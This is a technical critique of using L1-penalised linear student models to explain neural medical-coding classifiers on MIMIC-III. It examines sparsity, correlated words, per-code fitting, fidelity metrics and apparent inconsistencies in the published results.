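Wood-Doughty and colleagues emphasise how few parameters each student uses, but before the L1 penalty removes any, the students together have about seventy times as many parameters as DR-CAML. To have fewer than DR-CAML, the students would need to keep fewer than about 690 words per code on average, which means setting 98.6% of their coefficients to zero.

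The paper doesn't report how many coefficients the L1 penalty left non-zero. Tibshirani proved that a unique lasso solution has no more non-zero coefficients than there are documents, but with 47,724 documents that limit is too high to help much. Counting the zeros takes one line of code, and without that count nobody can judge whether the linear models are simple enough to read.

Even 690 words would be far too many for a person to consider at once. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research showing that people can hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five that interact. They therefore drop the L1 penalty and fix the number of features, k, in advance. One of their algorithms, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly improves the fit by a small step, keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. They also use an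 exact solver, which can prove that its answer is the best possible for small and medium-sized problems but not for their largest ones.

Koriche and colleagues use these methods to explain single predictions. The same approach could give each code a global student with exactly 20 words. The 8,922 students would have about 178,000 coefficients in total, and no code would have an empty or very long explanation. However, some codes may need more words than others to copy the classifier accurately, and a fixed k doesn't allow for that.

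### Shrunken coefficients and interchangeable words

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. In the first example, the largest coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.35 and the next from 0.12 to 0.02, so the strongest word now looks more than seventeen times as strong as the next, up from almost four times.

With unscaled counts, the reduction is α/v, which is largest for rare words. At α = 0.01, a word that occurs once in half of the summaries loses 0.04 from its coefficient, and a word that occurs once in every 200 summaries loses 2. Because the coefficients are on a log scale, a loss of 2 makes the student's estimate of each occurrence's effect too small by a factor of about seven. Names of unusual drugs and procedures could therefore rank well below common words that have less effect on the network's output. At α = 0.0001, the losses are a hundred times smaller and hardly matter.

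Correlated words cause a different problem. Suppose "myocardial" and "infarction" always occurred together, the same number of times. The prediction would depend only on the sum of their coefficients. If the best sum is 0.35, the fit could assign all of it to "myocardial", all of it to "infarction", or 0.20 to one and 0.15 to the other. As long as neither coefficient is negative, every split gives the same error and the same penalty, so the objective doesn't favour any of them.

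Tibshirani proves that the lasso has a single solution when the inputs come from a continuous distribution, but word counts are whole numbers, so this guarantee does not apply. In a small example with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms returned different solutions to the same problem, one with four non-zero coefficients and the other with three. All solutions still make the same predictions on the training documents, and a word can't have a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another, as it can in ordinary regression with more variables than observations. Tibshirani also shows how to compute the lowest and highest values that each coefficient takes across all solutions. If that range excludes zero, the word has a non-zero coefficient in every solution.

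When words are only nearly interchangeable, the lasso usually has a single solution, but a small change in the sample can change which words it selects. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) studied a case in which the outcome depends on a hidden variable and a weaker, visible one, and the data contains two slightly noisy copies of the hidden variable. They proved that, with enough data, the lasso will very probably select one of the copies first, with equal chances for each, and then the weaker variable before the other copy. A slightly different sample of discharge summaries could similarly replace "myocardial" with "infarction" in an explanation. Soft targets do not prevent this, because the choice depends on which documents are in the sample. A coefficient of zero is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a word, since the lasso may have selected a nearly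 interchangeable word instead.

### Refitting, elastic net and stability selection

Refitting corrects the shrinkage. The lasso selects the words, and a regression without a penalty then estimates their coefficients. In the example with uncorrelated words, this restores the values of 0.45 and 0.12. The second regression will overfit unless there are far fewer selected words than documents. Refitting also doesn't change which words were selected, even where the selection among correlated words was arbitrary.

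The elastic net deals with those choices by adding a penalty on squared coefficients. For a given sum of two coefficients, this penalty is smallest when they are equal, so "myocardial" and "infarction" would each get half. More generally, *Predicting survival times for neuroblastoma patients using RNA-seq expression profiles* states that groups of strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. The lists become longer, but a reader can see the whole group of related words. Wood-Doughty and colleagues included the elastic net in their search and chose L1 without reporting how close the results were. If the difference in agreement was small, the elastic net might have given the better explanation.

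Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection tests whether a word's selection depends on the particular sample. It draws a random half of the documents, fits the lasso, records which words have non-zero coefficients, and repeats this about 100 times. It keeps the words selected in more than a set share of the fits, usually between 60% and 90%. On the vitamin data, the first four genes it selected were all unshuffled. A version that also randomly varied the penalty on each gene ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

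The method also comes with a limit on mistakes. If each fit selects q words on average out of p, and the cutoff is π, the expected number of falsely selected words is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 50,000 words and a cutoff of 0.9, fits that select 200 words each would produce at most one false selection per label on average. The proof assumes that all irrelevant words are equally likely to be selected by accident, which is doubtful when some words are thousands of times more common than others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may break this assumption, though the limit held up well in their tests.

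However, stability selection handles interchangeable words poorly. If the lasso picks "myocardial" in half of the fits and "infarction" in the other half, neither reaches a 60% cutoff, so the method discards both. Faletto and Bien ran simulations with ten noisy copies of an important hidden variable and ten weaker variables. The lasso's selections were divided among the copies, so many of the weaker variables ranked above them. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted less accurately than the plain lasso.

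To fix this, they group correlated variables in advance and count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group. A group containing "myocardial" and "infarction" would then score close to 100%. The model can use a weighted average of the group's members as a single input, with more weight on those the lasso selected more often. An explanation would then list groups of words. This also reflects the data more accurately, because refitting the model cannot show which of two inseparable words the network relied on.

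The main obstacle is computation. The running time of stochastic gradient descent grows in proportion to the number of documents, so 100 fits per code on half the data take about as long as 50 fits on all of it. For 8,922 codes, that amounts to about 446,000 full fits. At three minutes each, they would take a single processor about two and a half years. The fits can run in parallel, and a hospital that wants to audit only a few dozen codes could finish in a few days.

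## What changes when each label is fitted separately

Fitting 8,922 regressions one at a time looks like a shortcut. With squared error and an L1 penalty, though, it gives the same coefficients as fitting all the codes together. A joint fit would minimise the sum of every code's objective:

Σₗ { ½ · mean[(tₗ − bₗ − w₁ₗx₁ − … − wₚₗxₚ)²] + α · (|w₁ₗ| + … + |wₚₗ|) }

Here tₗ is the network's log-probability for code l, and wⱼₗ is the coefficient of word j for that code. Each coefficient appears in only one code's part of the sum. Changing the coefficients for pneumonia can't affect the part for diabetes, so minimizing each part separately minimizes the whole sum. Negahban and Wainwright (2009) also observe, in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, that the joint problem with this penalty reduces to a separate lasso for each outcome. This also holds if every code has its own α.

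Fitting the codes jointly gives different results from fitting them separately only if something in the fit links their coefficients. scikit-learn's *MultiTaskLasso* links them by penalizing each word's coefficients as a group, with a penalty of √(wⱼ₁² + wⱼ₂² + …). If "insulin" already has a coefficient of 0.4 for one code, giving it 0.1 for a second code adds 0.1 to the L1 penalty but only 0.012 to the group penalty, so a word used for one code is more likely to be used for others.

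Another way to link the codes' models is to limit the rank of the coefficient table, so that each code's coefficients are a mixture of, say, 100 shared word patterns. That would cut the 446 million coefficients to about 5.9 million parameters, slightly fewer than CAML has, but the word lists would generally no longer be short.

A joint fit can also account for correlations between the labels' errors. With ordinary least squares, this doesn't change the coefficients, a classical result that Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) cite in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*. The correlations multiply both sides of the equations for the coefficients and cancel out. An L1 penalty adds a term that the correlations don't multiply, so they do affect the coefficients.

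### Correlations between codes

Coefficients fitted separately for each label can still reflect what the network has learned about codes that occur together. Suppose patients with diabetes often have kidney disease, and the network gives kidney disease a higher probability when a summary mentions insulin. The regression for kidney disease then has a positive coefficient for "insulin", although the fit never uses the diabetes column. A reader can't tell from the coefficient whether the network treats insulin as direct evidence of kidney disease or as a sign of diabetes.

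Dembczyński and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence between labels. Labels are marginally dependent if they are correlated across all documents, as diabetes and kidney disease are in this example. They are conditionally dependent if they are still correlated once the document is known. In one of their examples, two labels each have a 90% chance of applying to the same input. With those same probabilities, both labels apply 81% of the time if they are conditionally independent, and 90% of the time if they are always present or absent together.

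A network with a separate sigmoid for each code outputs 0.9 and 0.9 in both cases. Its probabilities therefore contain no information about conditional dependence, so fitting a separate student to each code doesn't lose any.

Whether the missing information matters depends on the task. Suppose a summary fits three codes equally well, and a human coder always enters exactly one of them. Each code has a probability of one third, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 assigns none. This minimises the expected number of wrong decisions about individual codes, but the resulting set is always wrong. Picking any one of the three would give the right set a third of the time. A program needs the codes' joint probabilities to identify a set with the highest chance of being right.

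Ranking labels is easier because it needs only their individual probabilities. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that sorting labels by these probabilities minimises the expected number of pairs in the wrong order. *Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features* (Kharbanda, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that precision among the top k labels also depends only on individual probabilities, and that separate classifiers with a suitable loss reach the best possible precision given unlimited data. Linear students trained on 47,724 summaries are far from that ideal, but conditional dependence between labels isn't what limits their precision among the top k.

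### What separate fitting gives up

When data is limited, fitting related labels jointly can still improve the estimates for each one. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) cites dozens of published results in which joint models did better even on measures that score each label separately. Dembczyński and colleagues explain that if two labels depend on the input in exactly the same way, pooling their examples doubles the data and makes the estimates less variable. If the labels are only similar, pooling also introduces bias, so it helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs that bias.

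Information about which labels occur together can help a lot with rare labels. Kharbanda and colleagues worked on problems where each label has a short text, such as predicting related Wikipedia pages from a page's title. They trained a classifier on the label texts alone, using the rates at which labels occur together as soft targets. On the Wikipedia task, its first choice was right 22.9% of the time, against 21.5% for the same classifier trained on the original examples. On a measure that gives more weight to rare labels, it scored 22.0, against 13.1 for the classifier trained on the original examples.

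This problem affects the students less than it would affect a model trained on true labels. DR-CAML learns from all the codes together, so its probabilities for a rare code reflect evidence from other codes. The students are fitted to these probabilities for every summary. However, a code may have a high probability on only 50 summaries, and the words that matter for it still have to be selected from those few.

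Separate fitting can also give related codes needlessly different word lists. The network might treat "myocardial" and "infarction" identically for two heart-attack codes, while the lasso for one code selects "myocardial" and the lasso for the other selects "infarction". Anyone comparing the lists would then see a difference that doesn't exist in the network.

A group penalty prevents this by selecting the same words for every label, as in scikit-learn's *Joint feature selection with multi-task Lasso*. Applied to the full list of codes, it would put words for hip fractures in the explanation for pneumonia. Negahban and Wainwright compared separate lassos with a related joint method for two regressions, which penalizes the larger of each variable's two coefficients. The joint method needs half as much data to find the relevant variables if both regressions depend on the same ones, but twice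 as much if they have none in common. The two methods need the same amount of data when the regressions share two thirds of their relevant variables.

The gain can be greater with more regressions. In simulations with two to eight regressions, *Sharp Threshold for Multivariate Multi-Response Linear Regression via Block Regularized Lasso* (2013) found that when all the regressions had the same coefficients, the data needed for each fell in inverse proportion to the number of regressions. So a group penalty might work well within a family of closely related codes, such as those for heart failure, but badly across all 8,922 codes.

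### Precision among the top codes

In the medical coding study, the problem is clearest in how the codes rank for each summary. Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured what share of the highest-scoring codes human coders had assigned.

| Model | Top 8 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.701 | 0.548 |
| DR-CAML student | 0.483 | 0.407 |
| HAN | 0.599 | 0.455 |
| HAN student | 0.519 | 0.406 |
| TransICD (50 codes) | 0.502 | 0.343 |
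| TransICD student (50 codes) | 0.479 | 0.333 |
| Label-trained baseline | 0.541 | 0.412 |

DR-CAML gets 5.6 of its top eight codes right on average, compared with 4.3 for the baseline and 3.9 for the DR-CAML student. The student's top eight must therefore omit at least 1.7 of DR-CAML's on average, and could omit many more. The overlap between the two lists would be more useful for judging an explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

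Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that the low precision comes from fitting each code independently, which prevents the combined model from encoding the codes' relative frequency. This is hard to reconcile with how the regressions work. The penalty doesn't apply to the constant b, and the best value of b makes the average error on the training documents exactly zero:

b = t̄ − w₁x̄₁ − … − wₚx̄ₚ

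Each student's average prediction therefore equals the network's average log-probability for that code. Even a student that used no words would score common codes above rare ones.

The other results in the table also count against the explanation. The baseline is a logistic regression whose loss splits by code in the same way, yet it beats the DR-CAML student. The HAN student also consists of separate regressions, and its top-8 score is only 0.08 below its teacher's, compared with a gap of 0.22 for DR-CAML. A joint fit with the same loss and penalty would give the same coefficients and therefore the same precision.

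The log scale could still distort how frequency is measured, because the average of logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average. A code with a probability of 0.9 on 50 summaries and 0.001 on the rest has an average probability of 0.0019, but its average log-probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.0010. A code with a constant probability of 0.0019 is equally common by the network's estimate, but its average log-probability corresponds to 0.0019, which is almost twice as high.

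The fitting program could also leave b short of its best value. When the word counts are in a sparse format, which stores only the non-zero entries, scikit-learn updates b with steps a hundredth of the usual size. If training stops too early, the coefficients of common words may compensate, making the predictions depend partly on the length of the summary. Comparing each student's average prediction with its average target would reveal this.

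In their preprint, Wood-Doughty and colleagues gave a different explanation, that the students' outputs are not normalised to be valid probabilities. That can affect any score that uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, but precision among the top eight depends only on the order of the codes within a summary. Converting every log-probability back to a probability leaves that order unchanged, as does dividing the results by their sum. Only a correction that differs from code to code could change it.

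A more likely cause is that the squared error doesn't compare different codes on the same summary. Suppose the network gives one code a probability of 0.5 and 8,900 others a probability of 0.001. The student predicts the first one correctly, and its errors on the others follow a normal distribution on the log scale. If their standard deviation is 2, a factor of about seven, roughly eight of the unlikely codes will outrank the likely one and fill the top eight. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected number is only 0.15. Small differences in fit can therefore have a large effect on the top of the list.

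The log scale adds to the problem because it penalises mistakes among confident predictions only lightly. Refitting the students on log-odds, still one code at a time, would show how much of the problem comes from the scale. A quicker test would be to adjust each student's output with its own slope and constant, fitted to the network's outputs on validation summaries. The preprint leaves normalising the predictions to future work, and the published version reports neither test.

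### An experiment with pooled covariance

White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, directly compares pooled and separate explanations of multi-label classifiers. White's method, FLEX, uses Fisher's linear discriminant, which looks for the weighted sum of inputs that best separates two groups. For each label, the classifier's yes-or-no predictions divide the examples into a positive and a negative group. If Δ is the difference between the two groups' average inputs, the label's weights are

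w = (S + γI)⁻¹Δ

The matrix S describes how the inputs vary together within groups, and γ is a small constant added to its diagonal for stability. FLEX computes one S from the positive groups of all labels. The alternative computes a separate S for each label and is otherwise identical.

White used five standard datasets with between 6 and 53 labels, covering genes, proteins, music, images and emails from the energy company Enron. The six classifiers were logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees, nearest neighbours and two methods that model combinations of labels. White trained each classifier on half the data and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. FLEX's scores matched the classifiers' predictions with an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 30 pairings of dataset and classifier, and above 0.96 in 25 of them. It did worst on the Yeast gene data with nearest neighbours (0.901)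 and boosted trees (0.911), whose decisions are far from linear.

The comparison of pooled and separate covariance used the random forests. Precision here is the share of the explainer's positive predictions that the classifier also made.

| Dataset | AUC, pooled | AUC, per label | Precision, pooled | Precision, per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.819 | 0.732 |
| Emotions (music) | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.736 | 0.637 |
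| Scene (images) | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.554 | 0.409 |
| Genbase (proteins) | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.334 | 0.967 |
| Enron (emails) | 0.994 | 0.814 | 0.889 | 0.323 |

Enron has 53 labels and 1,001 inputs but an average of only 64 positive examples per label, far too few to estimate how the inputs vary together. White measured the problem with the condition number, which shows how much small errors in a matrix can affect the solution. It averaged 63 million for the matrices estimated separately for each label and 344 for the pooled matrix.

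On Genbase, by contrast, fitting each label separately gave much better results than pooling. Each Genbase label corresponds to a distinct class of proteins, and White argues that pooling hides information specific to each label. White also blames the pooled matrix's poor conditioning, but the separate matrices were about six times worse on that measure.

White also varied the number of inputs per label and compared FLEX with separate decision trees and separate lassos. FLEX's agreement rose steadily with more inputs. The trees did best with few inputs, and on Emotions their AUC fell from 0.858 with about 3 inputs to 0.764 with about 20. The lassos were erratic with few inputs, sometimes selecting the best input and sometimes doing little better than chance. With about 20 or more inputs, FLEX matched or beat both on every dataset except Genbase, where a tree with a single input reached at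 least 0.993.

This comparison favours FLEX, because White scored it on the examples used to fit it, while the trees and lassos were tested on new examples. The lassos also used one penalty strength for all labels, and the budget was the average number of inputs per label. A separate penalty for each label might have made the results less erratic.

The advantage of pooling on Enron doesn't carry over directly to the medical student models either. White's separate discriminants did badly because each had to estimate its own covariance matrix from a few positive examples. The student models all use the same word covariances, computed over all training summaries, whether their regressions are run separately or together.

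White divided each label's largest weight by its average weight and checked whether different classifiers relied on the same inputs. On Enron and Genbase, the classifiers agreed more often when one weight dominated, with correlations between dominance and disagreement of −0.57 and −0.55. The correlations on the other three datasets were weaker and not statistically significant. Every classifier ranked the same word first for one Enron label, but for another, logistic regression and nearest neighbours shared none of their 20 most important words. Explanations from a student model may also deserve less trust when its coefficients are spread thinly over many words.

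### Computing cost

At three minutes per code, fitting all 8,922 students once would take about 19 days on one processor, or about four and a half hours on 100. The regressions don't need to exchange information while they run. Each one needs only the word counts and a single column of about 190 kilobytes from the 1.7-gigabyte table of targets.

The large vocabulary adds little to training time. According to scikit-learn's guide, training time depends on the average number of non-zero inputs per document, and each summary contains only a small fraction of the 50,000 words.

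An analyst can also refit one faulty student without changing the others. With a group penalty, adding a code could change the words selected for all the other codes. With separate students, if the hospital adds an output for a new code and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, the analyst only needs to fit one more regression. If the hospital retrains the whole network to include the new code, every probability may change, and the analyst needs to refit all the students.

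## How closely the linear models copy the network

Researchers measure how closely the linear models copy the network by running both on new documents and comparing their outputs. They have no agreed standard for the comparison. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use measures for evaluating explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Wood-Doughty and colleagues used three correlation coefficients, AUC and F1, and the same linear model sometimes scores well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

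### What each measure ignores

The strictest of the common measures is R², which compares the student's squared error with the variance of the network's outputs:

R² = 1 − mean[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

Here f is the network's output and g is the student's. A perfect copy scores 1, and a student that always predicts the network's average output scores 0.

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely a plot of g against f follows a straight line. It ignores differences in level and scale, so a student whose predictions are all half the right size still scores 1. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's calculated on ranks, so it ignores any distortion that keeps the outputs in the same order. Kendall's coefficient, which also uses only the order, is the share of pairs that the two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

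For AUC and F1, one first turns the network's probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. AUC is the chance that the student gives a randomly chosen yes a higher score than a randomly chosen no. It ignores the order within each group. F1 also needs yes-or-no decisions from the student:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the codes that both models assign, FP those that only the student assigns, and FN those that only the network assigns. F1 therefore measures the student's performance at one threshold, while AUC covers all thresholds. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) makes the same distinction.

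Suppose the network gives four summaries probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05 for a code. The table shows scores for three faulty copies, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Fault in the copy | R² | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities halved | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two lowest swapped | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Two highest swapped | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

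The first copy ranks the summaries perfectly and never assigns the code.

With thousands of codes, the scores also depend on how they are averaged. A macro average scores each code separately and weights rare and common codes equally. A micro average pools all combinations of summary and code, so common codes dominate the F1. A model can also get a high micro AUC largely by ranking common codes above rare ones. The label-trained baseline has a micro AUC of 0.937 against the true codes, but its macro AUC is only 0.561, barely better than chance. Wood-Doughty and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the codes for their correlations. If they did, predicting higher values for common codes would raise the correlations too.

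### Agreement with the three networks

These are the published results on the test summaries. The baseline is a logistic regression trained on the true codes, so its agreement with a network shows how similar two models can become just by learning the same task. The TransICD rows cover only 50 codes.

| Network and model compared with it | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall | Macro AUC | Micro AUC | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
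|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML: student | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.608 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.052 | 0.416 |
| DR-CAML: baseline | 0.036 | −0.195 | −0.135 | 0.734 | 0.936 | 0.012 | 0.353 |
| HAN: student | 0.736 | 0.519 | 0.543 | 0.975 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 0.454 |
| HAN: baseline | 0.204 | 0.036 | −0.139 | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.017 | 0.511 |
| TransICD: student | 0.838 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.507 | 0.592 |
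| TransICD: baseline | 0.587 | 0.662 | 0.419 | 0.894 | 0.927 | 0.476 | 0.580 |

Measured by AUC, the students copy DR-CAML very closely. When DR-CAML assigns a code to one summary and not to another, the student for that code scores the first summary higher 98% of the time, averaged over codes, compared with 73% for the baseline.

The F1 scores indicate much weaker agreement. If F is the micro F1 score, then F/(2 − F) is the share of codes assigned by either model that both assigned. That share is 26% for DR-CAML and its student, 29% for HAN and 42% for TransICD. Someone who wants to know why DR-CAML assigned a particular code may well find that the student didn't assign it. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a high-stakes prediction before using the student to explain it.

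For HAN, the baseline's overlap is 34%, so it matches the network's decisions better than the student does, although the student ranks better. The 0.5 threshold is a likely cause. A logistic regression trained on yes-or-no labels outputs probabilities, for which 0.5 is a natural cut-off. The HAN student's fairly strong L1 penalty pulls its predictions towards each code's average, which is close to zero for most codes, so few predictions will reach 0.5.

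Wood-Doughty and colleagues contradict themselves about this result. In a table caption, they call the baseline a surprisingly excellent student for HAN, but in the main text they write that the HAN student is dramatically more faithful than the baseline, and that the baseline is quite faithful to TransICD. The F1 scores for HAN support the caption, and the correlations support the text.

### Good rankings, poor decisions

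The log scale makes it harder for a student to reach the threshold. Suppose four summaries have almost identical word counts, but the network gives three of them a probability of 0.9 and the fourth 0.01 because its words are in a different order. The student has to predict about the same value for all four. On the raw scale, the best prediction is the average, 0.68, so the student would assign the code to all four and agree with the network on three. On the log scale, the best prediction is the average logarithm, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29, so the student would assign the code to none of them. A lower threshold would correct this kind of error.

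The rarity of the codes causes a different problem, which no threshold can fix. The 3,372 test summaries and 8,922 codes make about 30 million combinations. If DR-CAML assigns 16 codes per summary, close to the human average, about 54,000 of these combinations are positive. If the student ranked 0.5% of the negatives above every positive and the rest below, its AUC would be 0.995, the same as the published micro AUC. But any threshold low enough to include all the positives would also let in about 150,000 negatives, almost three for each positive. The best possible F1 would then be 0.42, about the same as the published 0.416.

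Wood-Doughty and colleagues report only F1. Separate figures for precision (the share of the student's codes that the network also assigned) and recall (the share of the network's codes that the student found) would show which problem is worse. The students' low precision among their top eight codes suggests that the threshold isn't the only problem.

They also don't say whether they converted the students' predictions back from logarithms before applying the threshold. If they didn't, a student would assign a code only if it estimated the code's probability to be above e^0.5, or about 1.65. Anyone repeating the study would need to check this step in the released code.

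The two measures can diverge widely in practice. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues ran CAML with its developers' released weights, they got a macro AUC of 0.892, almost the same as the published 0.895, but the micro F1 fell from 0.539 to 0.298.

Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, criticise the habit of using a threshold of 0.5 without justification. They cite *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), a replication study in which most models did significantly worse without a tuned threshold. One could choose a student's threshold for each code without true labels, by matching how often the network assigns that code on validation summaries.

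Gan and colleagues also recommend reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as a lower threshold lets a model find more of the right codes. PLM-ICD, the classifier with the best results in the replication study, had a macro AUC above 95% on three versions of the task, but its mean average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, stayed below 70%. Mean average precision, with the network's decisions as the right answers, would be a harder test of the students than AUC.

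The DR-CAML student's macro F1 of 0.052 needs extra caution. If neither model assigns a code to any test summary, the code's F1 is 0/0, which programs usually count as 0, so even a perfect copy could score well below 1. AUC is undefined for a code that the network never assigns, so the macro AUC has to leave such codes out. The two macro averages may therefore cover very different sets of codes.

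Macro F1 mainly measures performance on rare codes. According to *Code Like Humans* (2025), which cites the replication study, a code's F1 rises with its frequency up to about 100 training examples and then levels off. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that predicted the 500 most common codes perfectly, and no others, would have a macro F1 of 0.052 and a micro F1 of 0.842. The DR-CAML student has the same macro F1 against its network but less than half the micro F1, so it must also make many mistakes on common codes.

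### Errors in the published correlations

In the 2021 preprint, Wood-Doughty and colleagues gave the DR-CAML student a Spearman coefficient of 0.498 and a Pearson coefficient of 0.794. The 2022 version has these the other way round. Kendall's coefficient, which is 0.608, helps to decide between them. If two variables follow a bivariate normal distribution, Kendall's τ determines Spearman's coefficient:

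Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(½ · sin(πτ/2))

For τ = 0.608, this gives 0.80, which supports the 2022 order. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of the published Spearman coefficients for the other two students and for the baseline's agreement with TransICD.

The formula fails for the other two baseline rows. For DR-CAML, it gives −0.20, while the published Spearman and Pearson coefficients are 0.036 and −0.195. These two values are probably swapped. They are in the same columns in the preprint, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues seem to have corrected the student's row but missed the baseline's. For HAN, the formula gives −0.21, but the published figure is 0.204, so one of the two rank coefficients probably has the wrong sign.

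The baseline's negative rank correlation with DR-CAML, if real, is consistent with its micro AUC of 0.936. With 16 codes per summary, 99.6% of the comparisons in a pooled Kendall coefficient are between two combinations that the network rejects. The baseline could rank those in roughly the reverse order and still place most of the positives near the top. The order of tiny probabilities matters little in practice, so a student's advantage over the baseline on rank correlation overstates its advantage on the decisions people care about.

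The students' Pearson coefficients are all close to 0.5, far below their Spearman coefficients, and may be misleading for another reason. Wood-Doughty and colleagues describe comparing the students' predictions with the networks' probabilities. If the predictions were not converted from logarithms first, even a perfect copy of the network would have a low Pearson coefficient. For log-probabilities that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, the Pearson correlation between the logarithms and the probabilities is 0.51. This could also explain why the baseline, which outputs probabilities, scores higher than the TransICD student on Pearson but lower on both rank measures.

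### Agreement with the true codes

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also scored every model against the codes that human coders had assigned.

| Model | Macro AUC | Micro AUC | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.224 | 0.536 |
| DR-CAML student | 0.901 | 0.967 | 0.142 | 0.326 |
| HAN | 0.884 | 0.967 | 0.077 | 0.390 |
| HAN student | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.026 | 0.251 |
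| TransICD (50 codes) | 0.897 | 0.924 | 0.586 | 0.640 |
| TransICD student (50 codes) | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.426 | 0.478 |
| Label-trained baseline | 0.561 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.271 |

The DR-CAML student ranks summaries for each code almost as well as the network does, with a macro AUC of 0.901 against 0.906. However, its micro F1 is about two fifths lower than the network's.

The student's macro AUC is 0.901, far above the baseline's 0.561. Both are linear models of word counts, so something in the baseline's training must have held it back. One possible cause is noisy labels for rare codes, which soft targets would help with. Another is poor tuning.

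The baseline's results are almost identical to those Mullenbach and colleagues reported for logistic regression in 2018. They describe an automated search for the best settings for CAML and the neural baselines, but not for logistic regression. The baseline's macro AUC was slightly higher in the preprint, at 0.596.

Untuned baselines have misled researchers on this task before. Mullenbach and colleagues reused most of their settings from the full list of codes when they tested CAML on the 50 most common codes. In *Parameter Selection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tuned CAML for the 50 codes and raised its micro F1 from 0.614 to 0.684, which was better than most of the later systems that had supposedly improved on it. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* also found that weak configurations had lowered the scores of several published models. Until someone tunes the logistic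 regression with the same care, nobody can tell how much of the student's lead comes from learning from the network.

The macro F1 scores may not be comparable. Wood-Doughty and colleagues report 0.224 for DR-CAML, while Mullenbach and colleagues reported 0.086. Liu and colleagues point out that Mullenbach and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the codes and then calculated F1 from the two averages, whereas most researchers calculate F1 for each code and average the results. Switching to the standard formula can't explain the increase, because it never gives a higher score than the other formula.

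Macro F1 could have risen from 0.086 to 0.224 because it was averaged over fewer codes, about 3,400 if the omitted codes all scored zero. The baseline's macro F1 should then have risen too, but it is 0.011 in both papers. Wood-Doughty and colleagues may therefore have used different averages for the baseline and the networks.

The TransICD comparison has a more basic flaw, because the table's only baseline evidently covers the full list of codes, while TransICD covers 50. Mullenbach and colleagues also tested logistic regression on the 50 most common codes and got a macro AUC of 0.829, a macro F1 of 0.477 and a micro F1 of 0.533. The TransICD student has a higher AUC than that but lower F1 scores. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' claim that this student beats the baseline on F1 therefore depends on the baseline having a much harder task.

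Results on 50 codes are also a poor guide to the full task. Gan and colleagues found that these codes make up only 34% of all code assignments in MIMIC-III, and that every hospital stay has at least one code outside the 50.

### A close copy with poor predictions

In the medical study, the DR-CAML student predicted the true codes better than the baseline on AUC and F1. By contrast, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a linear student predicted medical insurance costs worse than a linear model trained directly on the data, even though it copied the network closely. The R² between the network and its best linear copy, which Eshbaugh calls the linearity score, was 0.92. On the true costs, R² was 0.67 for the student, 0.78 for the directly trained linear model and 0.87 for the network.

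Eshbaugh concludes that the student missed what made the network better than a linear model. That would explain why the student did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. The earlier formula for soft targets implies that the two linear models can differ only if the network's errors are correlated with the inputs.

If the student really was the least-squares optimum, a linear model could predict most of the network's error. With the variance of the true costs scaled to 1, the mean squared errors are 0.13 for the network, 0.22 for the label-trained model and 0.33 for the student. The label-trained model is the best linear predictor of the true costs, so the student's extra error of 0.11 equals the mean squared difference between the two linear models. That difference is the part of the network's error that a linear model can predict. Adding a linear correction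 to the network would therefore remove 0.11 of its 0.13 error and raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98.

The network's predictions would also have to vary too much. Only 0.02 of its squared error remains after the linear part is removed, so the label-trained model's error of 0.22 must come mostly from the non-linear part of the network's predictions. That part must have a mean square of at least 0.107. A linearity score of 0.92 means it is only 8% of the predictions' variance, so that variance must be at least 1.3, about a third more than the variance of the true costs. Models trained to minimise squared error usually give predictions that vary less than the true values.

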